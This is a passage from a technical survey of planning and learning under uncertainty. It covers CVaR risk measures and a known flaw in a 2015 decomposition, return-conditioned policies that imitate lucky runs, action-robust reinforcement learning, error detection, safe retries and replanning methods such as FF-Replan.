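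Caution about luck and caution about model error can therefore lead to the same choice. A robot that accepts its 1% estimate and minimizes the average cost of its worst tenth of crossings behaves like one that minimizes the average cost of all crossings while guarding against model errors within this budget. Designers can use this equivalence to choose the share. If they fear that the slip chance may be 2% instead of 1%, η = 2 is enough, because no trajectory becomes more than twice as likely. The corresponding CVaR, for the worst half, is 11.6, just above the expected cost of 11.45 at a 2% slip chance. Planning for the worst tenth protects against much larger errors and may be more cautious than the designer needs.

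As with most uncertainty sets, the protection does not extend to outcomes that the model leaves out, because multiplying a probability of zero by ten still gives zero. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) makes the same point about events of zero probability. CVaR can even favour an option because its dangers are missing from the model. The detour has a CVaR of 10 at every level only because the model gives it a fixed cost of 10. If the designers forgot to include landslides on the detour, lowering the share would push the robot towards the route where they happen.

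Chow and colleagues tested a CVaR planner on a map with 80 obstacles, where each move had a 5% chance of going astray. A move cost 1 and hitting an obstacle cost 40. They planned one policy to minimize the average cost over all outcomes and another, the CVaR policy, to minimize it over the worst 11%. They then shifted about half of the obstacles by one cell. In 400 runs on shifted maps, the average-cost policy failed more than 120 times and the CVaR policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the CVaR policy cost slightly more, 18.9 compared with 18.1. Keeping further from the obstacles helped the CVaR policy, but the theorem does not fully explain this result, because a shifted obstacle can occupy a cell that the original map treated as safe.

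### Why the right attitude to risk changes during a run

A planner that minimises expected cost can choose its next action from the current state alone. A CVaR planner must also account for how it reached that state, because whether the next outcome belongs to the worst tenth depends on what has already happened.

In an example from Gagne and Dayan, the worst tenth of outcomes is the tenth with the lowest rewards. An agent takes an action that leads to a reward of 2 with probability 90% and to a second decision with probability 10%. There it can accept 0 for certain, or gamble on a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2. At the start, the worst tenth consists of exactly those runs that reach the second decision. Gambling there yields 0.7 on average, which is better than 0, so the best plan is to gamble. But if the agent reaches the second decision and again considers only the worst tenth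 of what may follow, the gamble is worth −2, so it abandons its plan and takes the 0.

The agent should have updated the share of outcomes it plans for as it went. Every outcome that can follow the second decision belongs to the original worst tenth, so the correct share at that point is 100%, and the agent should maximise the average. Good luck lowers the share. After three safe steps on the ledge, the worst tenth of all crossings corresponds to the worst 7.2% of the outcomes still possible.

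The share can be updated exactly if the policy is fixed. In terms of costs,

CVaR_α(Z) = max_ξ Σ P(s′) · ξ(s′) · CVaR_{α·ξ(s′)}(Z | s′).

Here the adversary multiplies P(s′), the probability of moving to state s′, by a factor ξ(s′). Each factor lies between 0 and 1/α, and the changed probabilities P(s′) · ξ(s′) add up to one. The share in the next state is the old share multiplied by the same factor. In the example, the factor for moving to the second decision is 10, so the share rises from 10% to 100%.

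### The error in the 2015 planning method

Chow and colleagues turned this formula into a planning method. They tracked the current share alongside the state and chose the best action for every combination of the two, working backwards as in value iteration. The method appeared to find the best policy for all starting shares in one calculation, and other researchers adopted it, including to plan the motion of automated vehicles.

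*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the 2015 method can give wrong answers, however finely the program divides up the range of shares. The formula is correct for a fixed policy, but it can fail when the planner also has to choose the policy, because the method puts the moves in the wrong order. The planner should commit to a policy first, and the worst share of outcomes should follow from it. In the 2015 method, the adversary distributes the shares over the next states before the planner picks its actions, so the planner can adapt to a distribution that its own choice should have determined.

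Their counterexample again uses rewards and sets the share at 50%. The system starts in one of two states with equal probability. One state gives a reward of 10. In the other, the system can take 0 for certain, or gamble on a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of −50. The worst half of all runs averages −14 if the system gambles and 0 if it takes the 0, which is the best possible. The method computes a value of 4, which no policy achieves.

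A wrong value does not always lead to a wrong action, but it does in a second example constructed by Hau and colleagues. With a share of 50%, the method reports a value of 100 and picks an action whose true value is 0, while a different action is worth 50. Changing the rewards can make this loss arbitrarily large. The ledge example is unaffected because the robot makes its only choice at the start, when the share is still the one the designer set. The measured results on the obstacle map also remain valid, since Chow and colleagues ran the policies and counted the failures. The flaw removes only the guarantee that the policy was the best available.

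Godbout and Durand traced the failure to inconsistent shares. In the second example, the policy chooses its action in the critical state assuming the share there is 50%. But with that action, the runs through this state make up the entire worst half of all runs, so the correct share is 100%, and at 100% the policy would choose a different action. No assumed share matches the share that results from the action it leads to. Godbout and Durand also proved that the reported value is never worse than the true one, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

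Their other main result removes the method's main advantage. In the same example, plans for the worst 25%, 50% and 75% of runs all reach the critical state with a share of 50%, but the best action there is different for each. A policy based only on the state and the current share therefore cannot choose the best action in all three cases, whatever algorithm produces it. Godbout and Durand advise developers to plan for one chosen share instead. They leave open how to recognise an affected policy without evaluating it separately.

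Several methods remain sound:

- **Tracking the cost so far.** Bäuerle and Ott proposed this in 2011. For a fixed threshold w in the definition of CVaR, the planner minimises the expected excess over w, which is an ordinary planning problem once the state includes the accumulated cost. It then repeats this for other thresholds and keeps the best result. Choosing the policy and choosing w are both minimisations, so their order does not matter. The price is a much larger state space, because the accumulated cost can take many values and has no natural upper limit.
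- **Evaluating a fixed policy with the formula above.** Hau and colleagues gave a new proof that this works if the policy's actions do not depend on the computed shares.
- **Planning for VaR with the share as part of the state.** Hau and colleagues proved that a corrected version finds the best policy. The planner and the choice of shares then pull in the same direction, so swapping their order does no harm.

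*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) makes the same distinction for CVaR, where adding the accumulated reward to the state works but adding the risk level does not. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the decomposition by generating whole bad trajectories, so the budget applies to the run rather than to each step.

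### Risk over the whole run or at each step

The CVaR of a run's total cost is a static risk measure. The alternative is to apply a risk measure afresh at every step, to the immediate cost plus the risk already calculated for the next state. This is a nested risk measure, and its general form is

ρ₁(c₁ + ρ₂(c₂ + ρ₃(c₃ + …))),

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs of the steps and each ρ is a one-step measure, such as the CVaR of the worst tenth.

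Nested measures prevent the kind of reversal in Gagne and Dayan's example. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines a measure as time consistent if, whenever two plans cost the same now and one is at most as risky as the other from the next step on, whatever happens, that plan is also at most as risky today. According to *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011), a static measure can violate this by ranking one plan as riskier in every possible situation tomorrow but the other as riskier today. Nested measures also allow a planner to work backwards without tracking the cost so far.

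Even with a nested CVaR, some optimal policies may not keep to their plans. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) explains that an improvement outside the worst share of outcomes may not change CVaR, so a policy can tie for the best score and still contain a poor later decision. Giving some weight to the ordinary average removes this problem.

Applying a risk measure at each step amounts to a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, a connection that Chow and colleagues credit to Osogami. Whether this is very conservative, as they say, depends on the problem. On the ledge, a one-step CVaR of the worst tenth raises each slip chance from 1% to 10%. Working backwards gives 13.6, 22.2, 30.0 and 37.0, which is less than the static figure of 41.8 because a single slip ends the crossing, so unlikely events cannot accumulate.

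Nested CVaR's increases in probability compound if a disaster requires several failures in a row. Suppose the robot has a rope that fails to hold one slip in a hundred, and that it can carry on at no extra cost when the rope holds. The chance of a fall over the whole ledge is then 0.04%. For the worst 5% of runs, the static CVaR is 4.77, and the robot takes the ledge. The nested version multiplies both the chance of a slip and the chance that the rope fails by twenty, which gives 18.5. The robot therefore takes the detour to avoid a fall that happens once in 2,500 crossings. In a simulated problem by Gagne and Dayan, a nested planner accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid an extremely remote loss of 5.

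The static measure suits requirements about whole trips, because "the average cost of the worst tenth of trips" has a plain meaning and can be tested. Nested measures are typically hard to interpret, as *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) points out. For example, the 37.0 on the ledge is not the average over any share of crossings that the designer chose. A nested measure is more useful when the robot has to replan along the way and its later decisions must agree with its earlier ones. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) connects the two approaches by showing how to construct, under certain conditions, step-by-step measures that make a given policy time consistent. These measures are tailored to the policy and may differ from step to step.

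## Training policies for random outcomes and imperfect execution

Planning methods need a model with explicit states and probabilities. Many robots and all language-model agents instead use a learned policy, a neural network that developers train on recorded runs or through practice in a simulator. Training can leave such a policy fragile even when its average results are good. A policy that imitates successful runs copies lucky choices along with good ones, and a policy trained only with perfect execution gets no practice in the states that follow execution errors.

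### Policies that imitate lucky runs

One simple way to learn from recorded runs is to train a network to predict the next action from the current state and the return, or total reward, that the run went on to achieve. To use the network, a developer enters a high return and has the system take the predicted action. The Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with the type of network used in language models.

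The method can fail however much data the network has, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck*. In their example, an agent has three actions, and the recorded runs contain each of them equally often. One action always pays 1. The other two are gambles, one of which pays 1 half of the time but loses 2.5 on average. Among the runs that ended with a return of 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third won this gamble. A policy asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

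2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

The lost gambles are the evidence against gambling, but they ended with a different return, so they have no effect on the prediction.

The same fault is worse on the ledge. Suppose the recorded runs include both routes and the designer asks for a cost of 4. Only ledge crossings cost 4, so the policy always takes the ledge. If the chance of a slip is 1% per step, the ledge happens to have the lower expected cost. If the chance is 50%, the robot falls on about 94% of crossings, at an average cost of 94, and the policy still takes the ledge. It would also take the ledge if the designer asked for a cost of 100, because only ledge crossings cost 100.

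Paster and colleagues proved when a request can be relied on. A policy trained this way consistently achieves an outcome z only if

p(s_t | s₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}) = p(s_t | s₀, a₀, …, a_{t−1}, z).

The left side is the probability of being in state s_t after a given series of actions. The right side is the same probability among runs that ended with z. If the two are equal, selecting runs by their outcome does not favor lucky ones. On the ledge with a 1% chance of slipping, the probability of a fall is 3.94% among all crossings and zero among those with a total cost of 4, so the condition fails.

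Researchers could easily miss the problem because most benchmarks for learning from recorded runs, including simulated walking tasks and Atari games, are close to deterministic. In a deterministic environment, repeating the actions that once produced a return will produce it again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that the method finds the best policy only under stricter conditions than dynamic programming needs, including a nearly deterministic environment.

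### Replacing returns with average returns

Paster and colleagues' repair, called ESPER, labels each run with the average return of similar behaviour instead of the return that the run happened to get. It has three stages:

1. A network sorts the runs into groups. Training rewards it if the group helps a second network predict the agent's actions, and penalises it if the group helps a third network predict what the environment does next.
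2. A further network estimates the average return of each group.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the current state and this average.

The penalty prevents the groups from separating lucky runs from unlucky ones. If safe crossings of the ledge had their own group, knowing that a run belonged to it would reveal that no slip was coming, so safe crossings and falls have to share a group. That group's label is its average cost, which is 7.78 at a 1% slip chance and 11.45 at 2%. The detour's label is 10, so a policy asked for the lowest available cost takes the ledge at 1% and the detour at 2%.

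Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling example and two games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. An agent can stack pieces there and win quickly if the opponent doesn't block, or it can play soundly and always win. In their version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the agent has to build a tile worth 128 while new tiles appear at random. They also tested Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the average return of each action directly. The highest possible average score on every task is 1.

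| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives two scores for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four, 0.8 in its results table and at most 0.2 in its discussion. A simpler network trained on the same requests scored 0.24. The size of ESPER's advantage in this game is therefore unclear, but ESPER scored higher on all three tasks. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% of the recorded frames to all five million did not improve the return-conditioned policy.

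ESPER needs a good model of how the environment responds, and its results can vary with the training settings. It also corrects only the average, so a designer with a 5% limit on falls would still need a separate constraint.

### Imitating success in language models and agents

Developers train language models in a similar way when they generate many answers, keep the successful ones and train the model to imitate them. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) treats this and return-conditioned learning as versions of one method. Russo proved that a policy that exactly imitates the successful runs never has a lower chance of success than the policy that produced them, though the improvement can be tiny.

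Suppose the robot takes each route half of the time, the slip chance is 2%, and success means arriving without a fall. Ledge crossings succeed 92.24% of the time and the detour always does. The ledge therefore accounts for 0.9224 / 1.9224, or 48%, of the successful runs. A robot that imitates those runs still takes the ledge 48% of the time, and its success rate rises only from 96.1% to 96.3%. For a single decision like this one, Russo's result gives the relative improvement as

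(standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their mean)²,

which is 0.16% here. The robot would need 37 rounds of collecting new runs and imitating the successes before it took the ledge on fewer than 5% of trips.

The guarantee covers only the chance of success, so its value depends on how success is defined. If success means a cost of 4, one round of imitation sends the robot along the ledge every time, which doubles its success rate from 46% to 92%. But the robot also falls twice as often, and its average cost rises from 10.73 to 11.45. Russo warns that return thresholds can conflict with the true objective in this way.

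Russo also points out that a policy can copy the actions in successful runs but "cannot re-create the luck". This matters when an agent uses tools whose results vary, but not when a model only writes text, because then the next state is always the old text plus the new piece. For example, an agent might retry a payment that timed out without checking whether the first attempt went through. If the first attempt failed, the run succeeds, and a developer who trains the next model on all successful runs teaches it to skip the check.

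Weak but successful runs are common in coding. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,136 runs in which agents based on eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote code that passed the tests. They compared each run with other successful solutions to the same task and scored whether the agent explored, edited and checked the code in a sensible order. By their criteria, 10.7% of the runs were "Lucky Passes", with faults such as blind retries, missing checks or repeatedly breaking code that had worked. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. Widely used sets of training runs, such as SWE-Gym and SWE-smith, commonly select runs by whether they pass, so they would include Lucky Passes.

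A Lucky Pass is not always luck in the sense of the gambling example. An agent that retries blindly may succeed every time and only waste effort, whereas one that never checks its work depends on the code happening to be right. Sahoo and colleagues leave training on runs selected by quality to future work, so their figures show how many poor examples such selection lets through, but not how much those examples harm the next model.

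### Training against an adversary that disturbs actions

Choosing better examples does not prepare a policy for states that none of the examples contain. A neural network produces an action in any state, but the action is dependable only in states similar to those in its training. For example, a legged robot that never slipped during training has not learned how to respond when a slip throws it off balance.

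*Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) reports a related problem in a simulated maze. It measures how unfamiliar a situation is by the error of a separate network that predicts the next state. During long runs of a Decision Transformer, this error stayed above its normal range for long stretches. The proposed remedy discards unreliable parts of the run's history before the policy chooses an action, which cut the longest such stretch to about an eighth of its original length. This reduces the time the policy spends in unfamiliar situations but does not give it practice in them.

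Training with disturbed actions gives a policy practice with imperfect execution. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists noisy motors, limited power and failed parts among the reasons a robot may not carry out the action its policy chose. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) models such failures as an adversary with its own policy π̄. A number α between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's strength.

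In their probabilistic action-robust MDP, the adversary occasionally takes over completely:

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) · π(a | s) + α · π̄(a | s).

With α = 0.1, the robot's own policy π controls nine steps in ten on average, and the adversary controls the rest. This resembles a sudden push. In their noisy action-robust MDP, the adversary changes every action by a limited amount:

ã = (1 − α) · a + α · ā.

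Here a is the robot's chosen action, ā is the adversary's, and ã is the action the robot carries out. If the robot chooses a force of 10 and the adversary chooses −10, the motor delivers 8. The adversary's effect resembles a constant load, such as extra weight. In both versions, the best policy has the highest expected reward against the most damaging adversary.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give a Bellman equation for the probabilistic version. In terms of costs, it is

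V(s) = (1 − α) · min_a Q(s, a) + α · max_b Q(s, b),

where Q(s, a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then continuing under the same rules. Because Q includes the adversary's later moves, the policy avoids places where one wrong action would be disastrous. Tessler and colleagues show that this version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set. The designer needs to choose only α, instead of a range for every transition probability.

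The noisy version can require a randomised policy. In an example by Tessler and colleagues, the agent picks a number from −1 to 1, and its reward is the square of that number after the adversary disturbs it. With α = 0.1, if the agent always picks 1, the adversary can push the number down to 0.8, for a reward of 0.64. If the agent picks 1 or −1 at random, the adversary cannot consistently push against its choice, and the expected reward is at least 0.81.

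### The training procedure and its results

Tessler and colleagues adapted a standard learning method to train three networks together: the robot's policy, the adversary's policy, and a critic that estimates future reward. Training repeats these steps:

1. The simulator carries out an action from the robot or the adversary, or a blend of the two, with some extra noise for exploration, and stores the result.
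2. The critic learns from the stored results to estimate the reward that the combined behaviour will earn.
3. The robot's policy changes to increase that estimate.
4. After several updates to the robot's policy, the adversary's policy changes once to reduce the estimate.

In the probabilistic version with α = 0.1, almost every 100-step run includes at least one disturbance. By comparison, a robot that practised on a ledge with a 1% chance of slipping at each step would slip on about 39 of 1,000 crossings.

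The researchers used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to choose their settings. They tried values of α from 0.01 to 0.2, trained five policies for each setting, and tested each policy over 100 runs with body masses not used in training. The probabilistic version worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15, and worse at lower or higher values. The noisy version often did well, but small changes in its settings had large and unpredictable effects.

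They then applied the chosen settings, with α = 0.1, to other simulated robots and replaced some of the actions with random ones. In most tasks, both versions outperformed ordinary training, even without disturbances. The exception was balancing a pole on a cart, where the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings chosen for Hopper did not suit this task, or that the adversary was too strong for the robot to learn to balance the pole at all.

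Another experiment tested whether the robot has to experience the disturbances during training to benefit from them. The researchers kept the adversary in the learning calculations but let the robot carry out its own actions. The probabilistic version lost its advantage, which suggests that experiencing the disturbed states matters. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, so some of its benefit must come from something else. Tessler and colleagues suggest that planning against an adversary may also stop a policy from fitting its training conditions too closely.

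### Adversaries, random noise and sticky actions

A simpler approach is to replace some actions with random ones. Game benchmarks often use "sticky actions" instead, where the game has a fixed probability, commonly 25%, of ignoring the player's new action and repeating the previous one. This prevents a program from succeeding by memorising a sequence of moves. A grid world in Liu and colleagues' experiments illustrates how these disturbances train different skills.

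The agent there has to get from one end of a cliff to the other. Each ordinary move costs 1, and stepping off the cliff costs 100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route includes ten moves along the edge. Suppose that a disturbance replaces each move with probability 20%:

| Replacement for the intended move | Chance of ten moves without a step over the edge |
|---|---|
| Always a step towards the cliff | 0.8^10 = 11% |
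| One of the four directions at random | 0.95^10 = 60% |
| The previous move, along the edge | 100% |

Sticky actions do no harm on the straight stretch because repeating the previous move is correct there. They matter when the agent has to turn or stop, so they prepare it well for delayed reactions but poorly for slips. Random noise causes slips towards the cliff, but only a quarter as often as an adversary that always picks the worst direction.

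Liu and colleagues trained a policy against an adversary that controlled 20% of its moves. They then tested it by replacing moves with either random actions or a fixed harmful action, such as a step towards the cliff in the grid world or a 0.5-newton push to the left in the pole-balancing task. The policy generally earned much higher rewards than one from ordinary training, averaged over 100 runs per condition. Its success on the pole task, where Tessler and colleagues' method had failed, suggests that the earlier failure came from the training method or its settings rather than from using an adversary. Liu and colleagues also proved that the number of practice runs their method needs grows at almost the same rate as the minimum for ordinary learning.

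### Learned robot policies under changed physics

A robot can also carry out its action correctly and get an unexpected outcome because its body or surroundings have changed. Foffano and colleagues tested their method, which generates whole bad trajectories for training, on five simulated control tasks. They trained every policy with fixed physics, then changed quantities such as body mass, friction, gravity and motor strength. Their policies generally outperformed the alternatives, although performance fell under extreme changes in some tasks.

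This robustness came with little loss of performance under the original physics. On a two-legged walking task, the method achieved an average return of 4,358, compared with 3,489 for PolyGRAD, the method it extends, which lacks the deliberately bad trajectories. On Hopper, it averaged 3,280 compared with PolyGRAD's 3,347, a difference within the margin of error.

Comparisons with other robust methods are less informative. M2TD3, which trains for the worst physics in a chosen range, scored 362 on Hopper before the physics changed, while an ordinary method, PPO, scored 2,999. M2TD3 may therefore have done poorly under changed physics because it failed to learn the task. All of these experiments, like those of Tessler and Liu, took place in simulation, so they do not show how the policies would perform on physical robots.

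### Disturbances that the designer did not think of

Designers who add noise during training still have to decide what to disturb and by how much. Domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator's physics during training, depends on these choices. Foffano and colleagues note that it may fall short when conditions lie outside the range used in training. Widening the range is not always possible, because too strong a disturbance can prevent the policy from learning the task.

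The mass tests by Tessler and colleagues are evidence against the strongest version of this objection. The researchers disturbed only the actions during training, yet the policies also coped better with body masses that were absent from training. Extra weight affects a robot much like a force against its movement, and the adversary had already applied such forces. A designer therefore does not have to foresee the cause of a disturbance if training includes a similar effect. For example, a robot that has learned to regain its balance after a push may also regain it after slipping on ice.

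The objection still holds for effects that training cannot produce. An adversary that controls the robot's actions can make it step off the ledge but cannot make the ledge collapse, because none of the robot's actions would do that. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their approach does not cover every kind of worst-case disturbance. Similarly, a tool-using agent trained in a simulator that produces only error messages can learn to recover from failed calls, but it gets no practice with a wrong value in the usual format.

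## Noticing an unexpected outcome and recovering from it

Planning and training prepare a system before it acts, and both leave some outcomes uncovered. When one of these occurs, the damage depends on whether the system notices and what it does next. Recovery works as a loop:

1. Predict what the action should produce.
2. Compare the prediction with what the system observes.
3. If they differ, find the likely cause.
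4. Choose a response, which is itself an action with a predicted result.

The loop doesn't depend on a complete list of what can go wrong, and neither does a requirement that specifies an effect without its cause.

Observations rarely match predictions exactly, and most of the differences are harmless. A half-open door matters to a delivery robot only if the robot doesn't fit through the gap. *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) compares two ways of deciding when a difference matters. One program replanned after every outside event, and the other replanned only when its next action had become impossible. Both ran 100 times on each of twelve simulated problems. The program that replanned after every event spent roughly 4 to 50 times as long planning, but reached the goal more often on only two of the problems.

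### Explicit and silent failures

An explicit failure produces a signal, such as an error message, but a system can find a silent failure only by checking for it. Lussier and colleagues similarly distinguish detected errors, which a message or signal indicates, from latent errors, which are present but unnoticed. They list several standard checks: a second, independent unit that does the same calculation, a "watchdog" timer, a test of whether a value is reasonable, and codes that reveal corrupted data.

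Each check misses some errors. For example, a web service might return last year's price, 40 euros, in the usual format. The response arrives on time and uncorrupted, and the price is reasonable, so only comparing it with a second source can reveal the error. Even that comparison fails if both sources copy the same outdated list.

Lussier and colleagues also distinguish checks made during normal operation from those made while the system pauses its work. For example, a robot might pause to flex each leg on firm ground before stepping onto a ledge, which may reveal a cracked joint that no sensor reports.

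A robot that checks only the end result of a long action may notice a failure too late. In *An Introspective Approach to Robot Plan Execution*, Bell (2018) gave a wheeled robot learned models of how actions such as driving down a corridor normally unfold. As the robot drives, a program calculates how probable its behaviour so far is under the model. A run is suspect if this probability goes above or below limits set from normal training runs. In one trial, Bell made the robot lose track of its position after about 9 seconds. The probability became clearly abnormal only at about 20 seconds, so the robot drove for about 11 seconds with a wrong estimate of its position.

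### Missed alarms and false alarms

One of Bell's detectors responded slowly when the robot got stuck in a corridor, because the figure it monitored took a long time to leave the normal range. In a new building, the same detector classified a normal run as a failure because the figure was slightly outside that range. Widening the range would have prevented the false alarm but delayed the response to the stuck robot even further.

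How sensitive an error detector should be depends on how common failures are and on the consequences of missed errors and false alarms. Suppose an agent looks up 10,000 prices and 1% of them are wrong. A detector that catches 95% of the wrong prices and flags 2% of the correct ones raises 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about two in three alarms are false. A less sensitive setting might catch 80 wrong prices and raise only 50 false alarms. If each false alarm wastes one minute of checking and each missed error wastes 99 minutes, the sensitive setting wastes 693 minutes in total and the less sensitive one wastes 2,030. If each missed error wastes only 5 minutes, the totals are 223 and 150, so the less sensitive setting is better.

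In general, a system should respond when the probability of a failure, given what it has observed, exceeds

C_false / (C_false + C_miss),

where C_false is the cost of responding to a failure that did not happen and C_miss is the extra cost of ignoring a real one. With costs of 1 and 99 minutes, the threshold is 1%. The formula assumes that a response is available and works. It also treats a false alarm as a fixed cost, although a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause a crash.

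### Choosing a response

The same symptom can call for different responses. If a web request fails, the cause may be a brief network fault, which a retry would overcome, or a wrong address, which it would not. Suppose the first is the cause 80% of the time and each retry then has a 70% chance of working. After two failed retries, the probability that the address is wrong has risen from 20% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3²) = 74%.

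A system that records its attempts can use repeated failure as evidence about the cause. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) contrast such a system with a fly that keeps flying into a window. They also suggest that a system investigate by acting. For example, a factory vehicle blocked by an unknown object could nudge the object to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box.

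| Response | When it is right | When it can do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The cause will probably pass, and a repeat adds no second effect | The first attempt took effect |
| Switch to another way | The alternative does not share the cause of the failure | Both ways depend on the same broken part |
| Undo | The system saved an earlier state or can reverse the action | Other people have already relied on the result |
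| Fall back to a safe state | The system can get there safely | The way there is more dangerous than staying put |
| Stop and ask | Waiting is safe, and somebody competent will answer in time | The stopped system is in the way, or nobody answers |

A system can switch methods only if its designer prepared a second one or the system can find one itself. Dietterich quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky on why people are harder to paralyse than programs: "We usually know several different ways to do something". Bell's robot could find another way by learning from failure, and it changed its route to the outer corridors after several failed attempts to get through doorways.

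Computer engineers call a return to a saved state "rollback". Lussier and colleagues describe it as the most popular form of recovery, but say it takes time and resources and is poorly suited to strict deadlines. It also restores only what the system controls. A program can restore a deleted row in its database, but it can't unsend an email. In the alternative, "rollforward", the system looks for a new acceptable state from which it can continue, possibly with reduced service. A robot with a broken gripper might keep delivering packages if people load them by hand.

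Asking for help involves decisions that designers can make in advance. Marron and colleagues list some of them: whether to contact a human or a machine, whether the helper should be nearby or at a remote centre, and what information to send. They add that a system may not detect that it needs help. A passer-by should therefore be able to warn a self-driving car of danger, and a control centre should be able to stop the car.

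### When a retry pays twice

A time-out is an explicit failure, but it doesn't show whether the action took effect. When an agent sends a payment request and receives no answer, the request may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have made the payment and only the confirmation was lost. Retrying is right in the first case but pays the bill twice in the second. The agent observes the same thing in both cases, so it cannot tell from the time-out alone whether to retry.

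Programmers call an action idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which makes it safe to repeat. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, but raising it by one degree is not. Reading a web page is usually idempotent, but sending a message, placing an order and dispensing a dose of medicine are not.

There are two common ways to make a payment safe to repeat. The agent can attach a unique number to the request and reuse it on every retry, so that the bank recognises the repeat and returns the original result instead of paying again. This works only if the bank's software supports it. Otherwise, the agent can check whether the payment went through before trying again, though a single check may miss a slow payment that goes through just afterwards. If neither method is available, the agent should stop and ask, since a late payment is usually easier to fix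 than a double one.

Retries can also make a shared problem worse. If a thousand programs lose contact with a server and all retry every second, they may overload it just as it recovers. Programmers therefore make each program wait longer after each failure, vary the waits randomly so that the retries do not coincide, and limit the number of attempts.

### Replanning after a surprise

When the prepared responses run out, a system can make a new plan from wherever it has ended up. FF-Replan, a program that won the first international competition for probabilistic planning in 2004, relied entirely on this. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe the method:

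1. Turn the problem into one in which every action has a certain outcome.
2. Find a plan with an ordinary planner, which is fast because it can ignore chance.
3. Carry out the plan until the program reaches a state that the plan did not predict.
4. Plan again from that state, and continue until the goal.

The first step has two versions. The competition version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A later version turned each possible outcome into a separate action, as if the planner could choose what happened. The difference matters when success is unlikely but the program can try again without losing much. In a travel problem where each journey has a finishing step that rarely works, the first version treated that step as certain to fail, found no plan and scored 0 out of 30. The later version planned as if the step would work, repeated it until it did, and scored 30 out of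 30.

Both versions did badly on problems with dead ends, states from which the goal is out of reach. In one problem, a car can get a flat tyre on any stretch of road, and only one of the two routes has spare tyres along the way. The route with spares is the better choice, but the spares make no difference to a planner whose model leaves out flat tyres. Both versions reached the goal in 7 of 30 trials. Another competitor reached it in all 30, so a reliable solution existed. Both versions also reached the goal in all 30 trials of a variant where the driver can call for a spare. Calling has a cost of 100, compared with 1 for any other action, according to TU Dortmund's *Tireworld*, but it lets the driver continue after a flat tyre that would otherwise be a dead end.

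FF-Replan's overall success thus reflects the competition as much as the method. Yoon and colleagues concede that most of the problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) summarises an analysis by Little and Thiébaux of when ignoring the probabilities does harm. The problem must have more than one path to the goal, the agent's choices must affect which path it takes, and some choices must make a dead end less likely than others. The agent must also have some chance of reaching the goal after the worse choice, because otherwise even a planner that ignores probabilities would avoid that choice.

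In one example, a person is stranded on a roof after the ladder has fallen. The person can call for help, which will certainly come, or climb down with a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action assumes that the climb will succeed and chooses it because it is the shorter plan. Replanning cannot help after a fatal fall. One fix is to give each outcome a cost of −log(probability), so that the climb's 60% chance of success has a cost of 0.51 and a certain outcome has a cost of 0. The planner then calls for help. This fix still produces poor plans on many other problems because the planner searches for the single most probable course of events rather than the best policy.

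### Preparing branches in advance

The alternative to replanning is to compute a complete policy before acting. In *Short-Sighted Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Trevizan and Veloso note that such a policy never needs replanning if the model is correct, but computing one takes too much computation to be practical for large problems. The number of branches grows very fast. If ten independent events may or may not happen after an action, the policy must cover 2^10, or 1,024, combinations after a single step.

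Planners can also prepare some branches in advance and replan if the system leaves them. The method of Trevizan and Veloso covers every state that the system could reach in fewer than t actions, then plans again when the system reaches the edge of that region. A small t makes it behave like a replanner, and a large enough t gives a complete policy. The method did at least as well as the best competing planner on 81.7% of their test problems. Another planner they describe, Robust FF, adds branches until the probability of having to replan falls below a chosen limit.

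A limit on the probability of replanning does not account for how bad the unprepared outcomes are. With a limit of 5%, Robust FF would add no branch for a slip on the ledge, because slips happen on only 3.94% of crossings. Preparation matters most when there is no time to plan after the surprise, as when a foot loses its grip, or when the response needs equipment. A driver with a flat tyre has time to replan, but can fit a spare only if they packed one before setting out.

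### Staying close to safe states

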